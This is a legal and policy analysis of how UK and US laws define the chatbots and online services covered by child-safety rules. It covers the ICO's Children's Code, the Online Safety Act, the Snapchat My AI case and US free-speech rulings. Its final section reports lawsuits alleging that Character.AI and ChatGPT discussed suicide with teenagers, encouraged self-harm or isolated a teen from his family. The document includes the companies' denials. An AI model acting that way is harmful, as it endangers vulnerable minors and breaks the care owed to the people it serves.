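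Like COPPA, the code is a privacy measure, with 15 standards for how companies handle children's personal data. The ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a company has broken data protection law, but breaking a standard is not in itself unlawful.

### How many children are "significant"

According to the law firm Reed Smith's briefing *New draft UK ICO guidance on scope of the Children's Code*, the phrase "likely to be accessed" caused some confusion, and the regulator, the ICO, drafted guidance on it in 2023. The final version is the ICO's *'Likely to be accessed' by children*. A service meant for children is always covered. Any other service is covered if a "significant number" of children use it or are likely to. "Significant" means only more than a trivial number, and the children need not be numerous or make up much of the audience.

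What counts as trivial depends partly on how risky the service's use of data is for children, so this audience test also takes some account of risk.

To judge whether the number of children is significant, a company can work through a list of factors. Some concern evidence it may already hold: whether children can access the service, how many do, research on users' behaviour, advertising aimed at children, and complaints from parents and others. The rest concern content and design that appeal to children, outside research, children's use of similar services, the business model and the marketing. Cartoons, music and popular influencers count much as they do under COPPA. The number can be significant as a share of the service's British users or as a share of all British children. The second measure matters for very large services. For example, an assistant with 20 million British users, 2%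 of them minors, has 400,000 child users.

The impact assessment for the ICO's *Likely to be accessed guidance* records that the regulator considered setting numerical thresholds but preferred a list of factors. The ICO regards a fixed number as inflexible because services differ so much. Instead of a threshold, the guidance offers invented case studies.

| Invented service | Children using it | Result |
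|---|---|---|
| Dating site popular with young adults, 2 million monthly users | Over 50,000 aged 15 to 17 (2.5%) | Covered; it shuts children out with robust age checks |
| Dating site for over-50s, 200,000 monthly users | Probably fewer than 20 a month (0.01%) | Not covered |
| Adults-only social network, over 300,000 monthly users | Software flags 1–3% of logged-in users as under age | Covered; it adapts some parts for ages 13 and up and puts the rest behind an age check |
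| Pornography site with robust age checks | 8,000 reach the age-check page and get no further | Not covered |
| Sewing site for no particular age group | Some, such as pupils studying sewing | Changes nothing, because it already meets the standards |

The guidance says that these figures are not benchmarks. Even if companies treat them as rough hints, one whose figure falls between 0.01% and 1% has to guess whether it meets the test.

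A company that decides children are unlikely to use its service should record the decision and the evidence for it, and review both as its audience changes. If the ICO later disagrees, it will consider whether the company applied the guidance and can show how. Under COPPA, general services benefit from not knowing their users' ages. The UK approach partly removes that benefit, because a British company that never looks into its users' ages risks breaching its duty to account for its use of data. But the company still writes its own assessment and has an obvious interest in finding few children.

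### Shutting children out or meeting the standards

An adults-only service that finds it has child users can either apply the code's standards to all users, in proportion to the risk, or use age assurance to keep under-18s out, in which case the code no longer applies. Asking users to state their age is enough for a general service under COPPA, but is unlikely to be enough under the UK code. The code would cover an adults-only companion app even if all its child users had given a false date of birth.

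A company can also apply age checks to only part of its service. In one of the invented cases, the publisher of a popular game, officially for adults, receives many complaints from parents about children's purchases. It restricts the riskiest data processing to players whose age it has properly checked and redesigns the rest to meet the standards. The provider of a general assistant could similarly restrict a feature such as long-term memory, without making every adult prove their age before asking an ordinary question.

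The ICO clarified only in September 2022 that adults-only services could be covered. It reported 27 responses to its consultation on the guidance, two-thirds of them from industry. One critic, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data policy think tank, argued that it was disproportionate to make every service work through the factors, especially services that people of any age need to take part in society (CIPL, 2023). News publishers had made a related complaint about the draft code in 2019. They feared having to check every reader's age because teenagers read the news. The ICO answered that it did not want to keep children away from news.

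### Why a broad scope can be tolerable

The code covers many harmless services and tries to keep compliance easy for them, as three of its standards show. One makes the best interests of the child a primary consideration in designing a service. Another requires settings to be "high privacy" by default, unless the company can show a compelling reason for a different default. A third bars companies from using nudge techniques, meaning design that steers people towards a choice, to get unnecessary data from children or to make them switch off privacy protections.

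A service that collects little data has to do little to meet these standards. The sewing site already has high-privacy settings, so it needs no changes. In another of the ICO case studies, the provider of a game popular with people aged 25 to 40 learns that secondary-school pupils play it too. The game uses no nudge techniques and handles location data properly, and teenagers can understand its privacy notice, so the provider makes no changes. It doesn't need to offer a version for small children, because none seem to play.

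A mathematics tutor that pupils sign up for directly is plainly covered, since it is meant for children. It must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a document describing how it uses personal data and what risks this creates. If it keeps only a record of each pupil's mistakes, that document can be short and the product may not need to change at all. Nor does the nudge standard forbid a reminder to finish today's fractions, the kind of prompt that helped sink the FTC's proposal in 2025. (A different standard, on harmful uses of data, bears on features that exploit children's data to keep them online.)

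The test also covers general assistants, whether or not they act as companions. So many children now use chatbots that there is hardly anything to assess for the big assistants. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports figures that Ofcom, the communications regulator, published in November 2026: 81% of people aged 11 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with 64% of adults. More than half of the child users had used one for homework or hobbies, and 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to. Any distinction between homework help and personal conversations has to come from the duties. For example, a provider would probably have to justify an assistant that remembers a child's personal disclosures by default, but should find it easier to defend one that remembers the child prefers worked examples.

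Like COPPA, this approach is limited because its duties concern data. "Best interests" is broad enough that the regulator could object to a chatbot that tells a fifteen-year-old nobody else understands them, but it would have to tie the objection to the company's use of personal data.

### What changed after the code

Several large platforms changed their products in the summer of 2021, just before the transition year ended. Instagram began to make new accounts private by default for under-16s, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users aged 13 to 17, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. The timing suggests that the code contributed but doesn't prove it, because American legislators were pressing the same companies at the same time and most of the changes applied well beyond Britain. Almost any audience test that included teenagers would have covered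 all three platforms, so the changes are also little evidence of the value of covering borderline services too.

Fines are also a poor guide to the code's effect. In April 2023 the ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million for failings that included letting under-13s use the app without their parents' consent. But the ICO relied on general data protection law, and the conduct dated from 2018 to 2020, before the code took effect.

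### Snapchat's My AI, 2023 to 2024

The regulator soon had to deal with a general-purpose chatbot built into Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers. Snapchat's owner, Snap, released the chatbot, My AI, to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all users on 19 April, according to the ICO's *Other decisions* (2024). *Investigation into chatbot a warning shot for industry*, by the law firm Anthony Collins, describes how My AI used OpenAI's ChatGPT to answer trivia questions, recommend nearby restaurants and join group chats as if it were another member. Snap called it experimental and friendly.

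In June 2023 the ICO opened an investigation into whether Snap had properly assessed the risks. The ICO relied on two articles of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Article 35 requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before using personal data in a way likely to create a high risk. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company has not reduced, Article 36 requires the company to consult the regulator before going ahead.

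Snap produced four versions of its impact assessment during 2023. Anthony Collins describes the risk section as a cursory table. On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice alleging breaches of both articles. Silicon UK's *UK Data Regulator Takes Issue With Snapchat AI Feature* reported that the regulator was especially concerned about users aged 13 to 17, and that a final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering My AI in the UK until it had carried out an adequate assessment. Snap said it was "closely reviewing" the preliminary notice.

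Snap completed a fifth version on 22 November. According to Bird & Bird's *Snap My AI*, another law firm's analysis, this version added a discussion of how generative AI differed from Snap's earlier technology, including how much more sensitive data (about health, for instance) it might bring in. It also assessed risks to 13- to 17-year-olds in more detail and explained how far each safeguard would reduce them.

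The alleged breach of Article 36 arose because earlier versions of Snap's data protection impact assessment stated that My AI posed an unmitigated high risk to children, which would have obliged Snap to consult the regulator before launch. Snap produced evidence that the statement was a drafting error and that it had never held this view, and the ICO accepted this.

On 21 May 2024 the ICO closed the case without fining Snap or taking other enforcement action, although Snap had released My AI to every user seven months before it had an adequate assessment. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) examined the revised assessment under the four headings that Article 35 requires (a description of the processing, its necessity and proportionality, the risks, and the measures against them) and found no infringement. The ICO's announcement of the outcome, *We warn organisations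 must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), told the industry to deal with such risks before bringing products to market.

The investigation into My AI examined how Snap used data and how carefully it had considered the risks. Because it did not have to decide whether My AI was a companion, it could begin within weeks of the full launch, years before any statute defined a companion chatbot. This flexible approach also produced a narrow result. Bird & Bird points out that the decision did not consider whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law. The decision also did not settle whether a fourteen-year-old should have an artificial friend in the group chat.

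### The Online Safety Act puts another test first

The Online Safety Act 2023 deals with content directly. It reuses the idea of likely access by children, but only for certain categories of service. A provider in scope must carry out a two-stage children's access assessment. The provider first considers whether children can get onto the service, and may answer no only if its age checks normally keep them out. If children can get on, the provider considers whether a significant number of its users are children or whether the service is of a kind likely to attract them.

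If the answer to both is yes, the provider has to identify the risks to children and either adopt the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice or find others that protect children equally well. Ofcom's head of online safety reminded companies in an open letter of 28 August, *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance* (Griffiths, 2026), that these rules still apply while new ones are planned. Nine months after the children's duties took effect, Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content, as the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee told witnesses at an oral evidence session (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026).

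The assessment applies to a chatbot only if the Act covers it. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act covers services that let people share content with one another, services that search more than one website or database, and services that publish pornographic images, video or audio. A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act, however many children use it.

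These categories describe how a service works, which has little to do with whether it harms children. Suppose the homework helper from the first section looks up answers on several websites, while the companion app answers only from its language model, talks to one user at a time, and produces no pornography. The Act would cover the homework helper but not the companion app.

Even a chatbot in one of the categories is only partly covered. The main duties apply to content that users share or that comes from search results, according to Ofcom (2026), so they do not cover a private reply that the model composes without searching. This left the status of general assistants unclear. In November 2025 Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025) named ChatGPT as an example of an AI search chatbot. A week later, Figueiredo (2025), in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*,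 reported that Ofcom had admitted such chatbots were in a grey area. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* records a parliamentary committee chair's complaint that ministers and Ofcom had given conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI at all.

### Grok and the repair

This technicality became a political problem because of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, people were using Grok's account on the social network X to make sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January because users were sharing the images there. Grok was also available as a separate service, but Ofcom said on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on that service. It could only examine whether xAI had broken the rule that pornographic services must check ages.

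Ofcom can use that rule against some companion-like products. On 15 January it opened an investigation into Novi, which runs the generative AI service joi, over age checks and its children's access assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced investigation into Novi*. But Ofcom can't use the rule against a companion that encourages self-harm in text and never produces a pornographic image.

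In March, ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) acknowledged in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that the Act's application to generative AI was "uneven", and proposed a power to bring the missing services under it by regulation. The power became law in the Crime and Policing Act on 29 April. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, it extends to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content. This capability test is about as broad as one could write, though the power is limited to illegal content.

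The government also planned rules specifically for children, under a different Act passed on the same day. The technology department's June progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (DSIT, 2026), proposed to bar under-18s from chatbots "whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships". General-purpose chatbots would stay open to children, but users would have to prove they were adults to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

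The first rule is a purpose test and the second restricts features, and they work better together than either would alone. A company could escape the purpose test by presenting its romantic app as a storytelling app, but it would still have to lock the sexual features. A homework assistant without such features would not have to do anything. A purpose test alone invites disputes over borderline cases, as the government is finding with its planned ban on social media for under-16s. Smith (2026) reports in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that a minister said the ban would cover platforms "whose purpose is to enable online interaction", and that the Culture Secretary then suggested it might extend to online marketplaces with messaging.

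Neither chatbot rule deals with a child's emotional attachment to a chatbot that is never sexual. To address this, the July response, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (DSIT, 2026), proposed mandatory breaks for all under-18s. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service would be exempt. The response mentions no exemption for tutors, although it acknowledges that a humanlike persona can help a child practise a foreign language. Applying the rule to tutors would cause little disruption if the break came after an hour, but more if it came in the middle of every lesson. The government has left the length and frequency of breaks to expert advice and the exact definitions to later regulations.

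These proposals came from Keir Starmer's government, which left office in 2026. In late August Ofcom still listed the restriction on sexualised chatbots among the rules it expected. Some of those rules are due from spring 2027.

Its successor opened a consultation on the illegal-content power on 8 December 2026. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the announcement by the department now responsible, gives the example of a standalone chatbot that writes its own answers without searching the live internet and doesn't let users share them. The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Its questions concern which services the regulations should cover and what those services should have to do. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that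 year. Providers would then have to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or encouragement of suicide, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The Act's other duties to children, which concern material that is legal for adults but harmful to minors, would not automatically apply to a standalone companion. They would apply to a search service that turned up instructions for an eating disorder. If a companion gave a child the same instructions in its own words, the new power would cover them only if they were illegal.

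## Scope definitions in American courts, 2011 to 2026

In the United States, a company that objects to a child-safety law can ask a federal court to strike it down, and a badly drawn scope definition gives the company an argument. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and American courts apply it to video games and to much of what websites do. An over-inclusive definition can therefore restrict speech that the state has no good reason to restrict, while an under-inclusive one can suggest that the state is not really pursuing its stated aim.

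Most chatbot laws date from 2025 or 2026, so the relevant court cases are mainly about laws on games and social media. The usual plaintiff is NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix.

### The tests judges apply

A judge first decides whether the law burdens protected expression. If it does, the judge asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of the topic or message. A law that made every chatbot pause after an hour with a minor would be content-neutral, while one that required a pause only when the conversation turned to romance would be content-based.

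A content-based law must normally pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, meaning that no less restrictive measure would do. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Courts readily accept that protecting children is a compelling interest, so the dispute is usually about tailoring. According to Judge Clay's lead opinion in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), an over-inclusive law infringes more speech than necessary, while under-inclusion may show that a law does not advance its stated interest.

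Vagueness is a separate objection, based on the right to due process. A law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials enforce it arbitrarily. Courts are stricter about this when the law affects speech.

Plaintiffs often challenge a law as a whole (a facial challenge) rather than its effect on a particular company (an as-applied challenge). In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made facial challenges on free-speech grounds harder. The challenger must now work out everything the law applies to and show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. This can make a broad law easier to defend, because the challenger has more products to investigate.

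### Violent video games

In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. The law covered games that let players kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being, if the game also met an offensiveness test adapted from obscenity law. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

The Court found the law both under-inclusive and over-inclusive. It was under-inclusive as a protection against aggression. California relied on research linking violent games to aggression, but the same research had found similar effects from cartoons, which the law did not restrict. A child could also play any of the games if a parent, aunt or uncle bought it. The state also said it was helping parents, but the law was over-inclusive for that purpose because it applied even to children whose parents had no objection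 to the games.

In Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011), California conceded that it had no proof that playing violent games directly harms children. A state that covers companion apps but leaves out general assistants capable of the same conversations should expect the objection California faced for restricting violent games but not cartoons. It would need evidence that companion apps are more harmful, or at least a good reason to start with them.

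### California's copy of the British test

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, passed unanimously in 2022, uses the British phrase "likely to be accessed by children" and applies it to everyone under 18. It covers only for-profit businesses above a certain size. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, lists the Act's six indicators for whether children are likely to use a service, some of which concern what the service publishes and others only who uses it.

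| Indicator | What a company has to examine |
|---|---|
| The service is directed to children under COPPA | Content, marketing and audience |
| Reliable evidence shows that a significant number of children routinely use it | Audience data |
| It carries advertisements marketed to children | Content of the advertisements |
| It is the same as, or substantially similar to, a service that many children routinely use | The other service and its audience |
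| It has design elements known to interest children, such as cartoons, games or music | Content |
| The company's own research shows that children are a significant part of the audience | Audience data |

NetChoice sued before the Act took effect, and in 2023 a federal trial court blocked all of it with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. In 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that order because the trial court had not done the analysis that *Moody* requires. But it kept the block on the duty to assess and reduce the risk that a service exposes children to harmful material. The appeals court treated this duty as a regulation of companies' speech because it made them give an opinion on whether content was harmful. British regulators had used a similar duty, the data protection impact assessment, to investigate Snapchat's chatbot.

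NetChoice then challenged the scope definition itself, and the trial court agreed that it was content-based. The court reasoned that a company could not apply the six indicators without evaluating content, so strict scrutiny applied to every duty in the Act. The court blocked the entire Act a second time.

On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit reversed this part of the ruling. Judge Smith read the Act as requiring only one indicator. A company with many child users is therefore covered whatever it publishes, and it can establish this from audience data it often already has. The state had pointed out that children can use ride-hailing apps, ticket sellers, payment services and mathematics software even when these are not aimed at them. NetChoice had not addressed these examples or shown, as *Moody* requires, how the definition would apply to such a wide range of businesses.

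The panel left open whether the indicators about cartoons and advertisements target expression, and told the trial court to reconsider the definition with fuller evidence. It did not hold that the definition is constitutional. Even so, Tech Policy Press's *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* suggests that legislators could use this and related rulings as a guide.

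The guide suggests counting child users to decide which products a chatbot law covers, but audience data cannot distinguish a companion from a tutor. Among the six test products, the general assistant has 5 million users who are minors and the school tutor has only minors, so counting child users alone could bring both under the law. The Act's size threshold might exempt a small tutoring company, but it would also exempt a small companion company.

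The Ninth Circuit also kept several of the Act's duties blocked because they were vague. One barred companies from using a child's data in ways they had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the child's wellbeing. California gave the example of using the data to connect a child with an abuser, but Judge Smith thought the hard cases were lost sleep, distraction and hurt feelings. Other clauses allowed some uses of data if they were in "the best interests of children". Family courts apply a similar phrase to one child whose circumstances they know, but a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supports the Act, replies in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* that California could remove the vague wording and keep the substance. It adds that newer design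 codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already avoid these terms.

The panel did lift the block on the duty to estimate users' ages, though it asked the trial court to look at that duty again. A company may skip the estimate if it gives every user the privacy protections meant for children, so the duty does not necessarily keep anyone from any content.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned after the ruling that the Act might still be unenforceable for some time. NetChoice could renew its challenge, and California had agreed to pause enforcement temporarily the last time NetChoice did so.

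### Ohio's list of factors

Ohio's Parental Notification by Social Media Operators Act, signed in July 2023, combines a function definition with an audience test. It covers services that let users interact socially, create a profile, list their connections and post content for others, if the services target children under 16 or such children can reasonably be expected to use them. To apply the audience test, officials and judges may consider 11 factors, which closely match COPPA's. A covered service must get a parent's consent before a child opens an account.

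A trial court blocked the Act in January 2024 and struck it down in April 2025. On June 18, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed 2–1, though each judge took a different view. Judge Clay held that the Act was content-based but passed strict scrutiny. Judge Batchelder did not decide whether it passed, because NetChoice had not provided the analysis that *Moody* requires. Judge Ritz thought it failed. The ruling is weak support for a state that wants to copy COPPA's factors, since only one judge found that a law using them survived strict scrutiny.

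Judge Clay gave two reasons for calling the Act content-based. First, its factors, such as subject matter and music, put a heavier burden on material that appeals to children. Second, the Act exempts sites where users interact only by commenting on the posts of an "established and widely recognized" news outlet, so an official must look at a site's subject matter to tell whether it is exempt.

The Act survived in Clay's analysis partly because Ohio had better evidence than California had in *Brown*. Ohio relied on the US Surgeon General and on researchers who had linked social media to depression and other serious harms, while NetChoice offered no evidence that other media had the same effects. Clay also accepted that the Act might cover some sites without the features that worried Ohio, such as notifications and algorithmic feeds. But NetChoice had not said which of its members ran such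 sites, and a whole law is not invalid just because it fits a few sites badly.

NetChoice's vagueness argument failed because the function definition at the front of the Act had already limited it to social media companies, few of which could seriously doubt that children use them. Clay still agreed that there is no clear line between celebrities who attract children and those who don't, and was not persuaded that copying a federal list made the factors any clearer. A chatbot law could likewise define a companion product first and apply a loose audience test only to the products that meet the definition. That definition would have to be clear enough to settle most questions of coverage, which is easier for a service with profiles and posts than for one that provides companionship.

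In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (Calvert, 2026), the free-speech scholar Clay Calvert calls for the ruling to be reversed. On August 5, the Sixth Circuit refused to reconsider the ruling (MediaPost, *Court Refuses To Reconsider Ohio Parental Consent Law*, 2026), but twelve days later it said that Ohio could not enforce the Act yet (MediaPost, *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now*, 2026). In October, NetChoice previewed its petition to the Supreme Court (MediaPost, *NetChoice To SCOTUS*, 2026).

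### Arkansas and the price of exemptions

Arkansas's Social Media Safety Act of 2023 required social media companies to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor could open an account. The Act covered platforms that people used primarily to interact socially, and it exempted various other kinds of service. At a 2023 hearing, the state's expert testified that the Act did not cover Snapchat, but the state's lawyer said that it did.

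The trial court blocked the Act that year, and on March 31, 2025, Judge Timothy Brooks made the block permanent in *NetChoice v. Griffin* (2025). According to Bloomberg Government's *Arkansas Social Media Verification Law Struck Down by Judge*, Brooks held that which companies had to comply with the Act depended on both content and speaker. The Act therefore faced strict scrutiny, which it failed because it restricted access to content in general rather than to content that harms minors.

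Courts in other states have ruled the same way on similar clauses, as Judge Smith notes. A Mississippi law covered social interaction but left out news, sports, commerce and online video games. A Utah law distinguished social sites from those where people shop, read the news or learn. Trial courts found both definitions content-based, although the exemptions look like sensible attempts to spare harmless services.

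### The drafter's bind

A chatbot law faces the same difficulty. A law restricting "any chatbot that minors use" does not mention content, but it covers tutoring chatbots, general assistants and talking toys alike. If the state then exempts chatbots that teach school subjects, a judge has to know what a chatbot talks about to decide whether the law covers it, and the state may have to defend the entire law under strict scrutiny. Without the exemption, the law burdens tutoring chatbots, and a challenger can call it over-inclusive.

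The topic limit is particularly vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because, however clear it is, it is openly a rule about topics. A purpose test might have the same problem. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court warned that a law can be content-based if it defines the speech it regulates by function or purpose. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court clarified that such a distinction is not automatically content-based. Courts could therefore find a definition based on "companionship" either content-based or content-neutral.

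Exemptions can also help the state. In the Ohio case, the state argued that the provisions NetChoice attacked as content-based narrowed the law to the sites likely to harm children. An exemption for tutors may trigger strict scrutiny but also make the law easier to defend under it. Because strict scrutiny is hard to pass, the exemption is worth including only if the state has strong evidence about the products the law still covers.

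Drafters can also look for exemptions that don't depend on topic. A law might exempt products that children can use only through school-controlled accounts, which would exempt a school's AI tutor regardless of what it teaches. Courts may still object that this favours certain speakers, and the exemption would not cover a good tutor sold directly to families.

A law can also avoid being content-based by defining its scope through a feature, if the feature is neutral. A separate California law restricts personalised feeds for minors, and it applies to a website whether the feed contains social posts or anything else. The Ninth Circuit decided in 2025 that this definition did not make the law content-based. TikTok, Meta and YouTube then asked a trial court to block the feed rules, and the court refused on August 5, 2026 (Davila, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Arkansas's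 broader Act 901 banned platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they know will have harmful effects. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025 for restricting too much protected speech (Bloomberg Law, *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech*, 2025). Different judges decided these cases on different evidence, so the contrast does not prove that naming a specific feature led to the different outcomes.

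Companion features also vary in how much they depend on content. Remembering past conversations is fairly neutral, because software can remember a child's algebra mistakes or a child's secrets. Asking unprompted about the user's feelings probably identifies companions better than memory does, but courts are more likely to treat it as content-based because it is defined by what the chatbot says.

### Pornography and the lighter test

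Texas requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Although this definition depends entirely on content, the Supreme Court applied only intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Minors have no constitutional right to see material that is obscene for them, and the Court regarded the age check as an incidental burden on adults, who do have that right. It also allowed Texas to focus on sites with a high proportion of such material, even though children can also find pornography through search engines and social media.

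Legislators could apply this reasoning most easily to sexual roleplay with minors. A chatbot that fosters dependence by telling a teenager how much it misses them is not producing obscenity, so a law against such messages would need a different defence. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, sees *Paxton* as part of a Supreme Court shift towards a narrower view of free speech. Judge Smith gave the decision less weight in the California case, noting that the Court had considered age checks for access to content but had not ruled on age estimation in general.

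### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

These limits matter much less if the First Amendment does not protect what chatbots produce. In Florida, the mother of a teenage user who had died sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that the company argued the First Amendment barred the claims because they were really an attack on expression.

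On May 21, 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its product with video games and other protected media without explaining why "words strung together" by a language model are expressive. Conway also allowed product-liability claims about defects in the app's design, but not about the ideas it expressed.

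In January 2026 the parties and several other families who had sued agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. It gives legislators little to rely on, because it came from a single trial judge who declined to decide the point early in the case.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue for First Amendment protection of AI output without claiming that software has rights. They point out that the companies that build chatbots make choices about what they will say, that users have a right to read the answers, and that many users draw on the answers to create their own speech. Sunstein (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, also thinks that AI itself probably has no speech rights but that its human audience does. He adds that speech that is unprotected when a person produces it, such as defamation, remains unprotected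 when a machine produces it.

Branum told Bloomberg Government that without protection, a government could, for example, limit chatbots to output that recognises only two genders, or only marriages between people of the same race, and could impose its view on other political questions in the same way. Branum compares the chatbot lawsuits with *Brown*.

The argument against protection is that no person chooses or intends the particular words a chatbot produces. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Barrett raised a similar doubt about platforms that let an AI tool make decisions about content, because the technology may weaken the link between those decisions and a person's right to speak. This argument is stronger against a company's rights than against its users', because a teenager reading a chatbot's account of an election has an interest in receiving it even if nobody wrote it. But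 that interest gives less reason to protect a design that keeps the teenager talking after they have tried to leave, and a law limited to that conduct would have a better chance of being upheld than one about the ideas a chatbot may express.

Trade associations can challenge a chatbot law without winning the whole argument about AI speech. They can rely on users' rights, as Character Technologies did, and then argue, as NetChoice did in California, that a content-based scope definition subjects every duty in the law to strict scrutiny. In November 2026, NetChoice brought new cases against New York and Vermont over children's online laws (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*).

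Minnesota banned technology that makes fake nude pictures of real people, effective August 1, 2026. xAI, the maker of Grok, sued a few days before that date (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning ‘nudification’ technology*). In a complaint quoted by The Center Square, xAI objects that the law contains "no knowledge, intent, or purpose requirement" and depends only on whether a user manages to create a banned image. On this reading, the maker of a general image generator is liable for a banned image it tried to prevent, just as the maker of an app sold for undressing people would be. A federal appeals court has put the law on hold, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*.

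Makers of general assistants would likely raise the same objection to a capability test for companion chatbots. Adding a purpose requirement would resolve that objection, but would again let companies avoid the law by relabelling their apps.

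## Where chatbots have harmed minors, 2023 to 2026

A separate legal category for companion chatbots makes sense if the harm to children comes mainly from products sold as companions, because a law could then leave general assistants alone and miss little. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial that discusses California's companion law, calls these products "fundamentally distinct from task-oriented digital assistants" because their makers design them to simulate empathy, remember conversations and sustain an emotional connection. The evidence since 2023 suggests that companion products are the main source of some harms but not of others.

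### The cases against Character.AI

The earliest death in the lawsuits was in November 2023, when a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had been talking with characters on Character.AI died by suicide. The best-known case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, earlier that year. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, describes months of conversations in which the chatbot discussed suicide with the boy at length without encouraging him to talk to his family or a professional. Two families in Texas alleged other kinds of harm, including sexualised conversations with a girl who was about nine when she began using the app.

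No court has decided whether the conversations caused these harms. In January 2026, Garcia settled with the company, its founders and Google. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas on terms that ABC 17 News could not immediately obtain. The judge then dismissed Garcia's suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

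Kentucky's attorney general later alleged that Character.AI's chatbots sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, Reuters). The conversations date from 2025, and some allegedly involved children. Oberoi (2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*) could not get the app to behave this way in October 2026, but the company had added safety measures by then, so this reveals little about the earlier version. Character.AI had stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. It has since gone bankrupt, according to Harrison Dupré (2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

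### The Raine case

Legislators could treat these cases as a problem with one kind of app until August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The parents allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family when he told it about his distress. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

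OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it. These claims and the parents' account could both be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and discourage a teenager from confiding in a parent in another. OpenAI has separately acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

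*Raine v. OpenAI* weakened the argument for regulating companion apps alone. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, argues in its *Litigation Case Study* that because OpenAI markets ChatGPT as a general-purpose chatbot, the case points to problems across chatbot products. The month after the suit was filed, the FTC included OpenAI in its inquiry into AI companions. The legal claims, which include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, do not require a court to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion.

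General assistants now face many such suits. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

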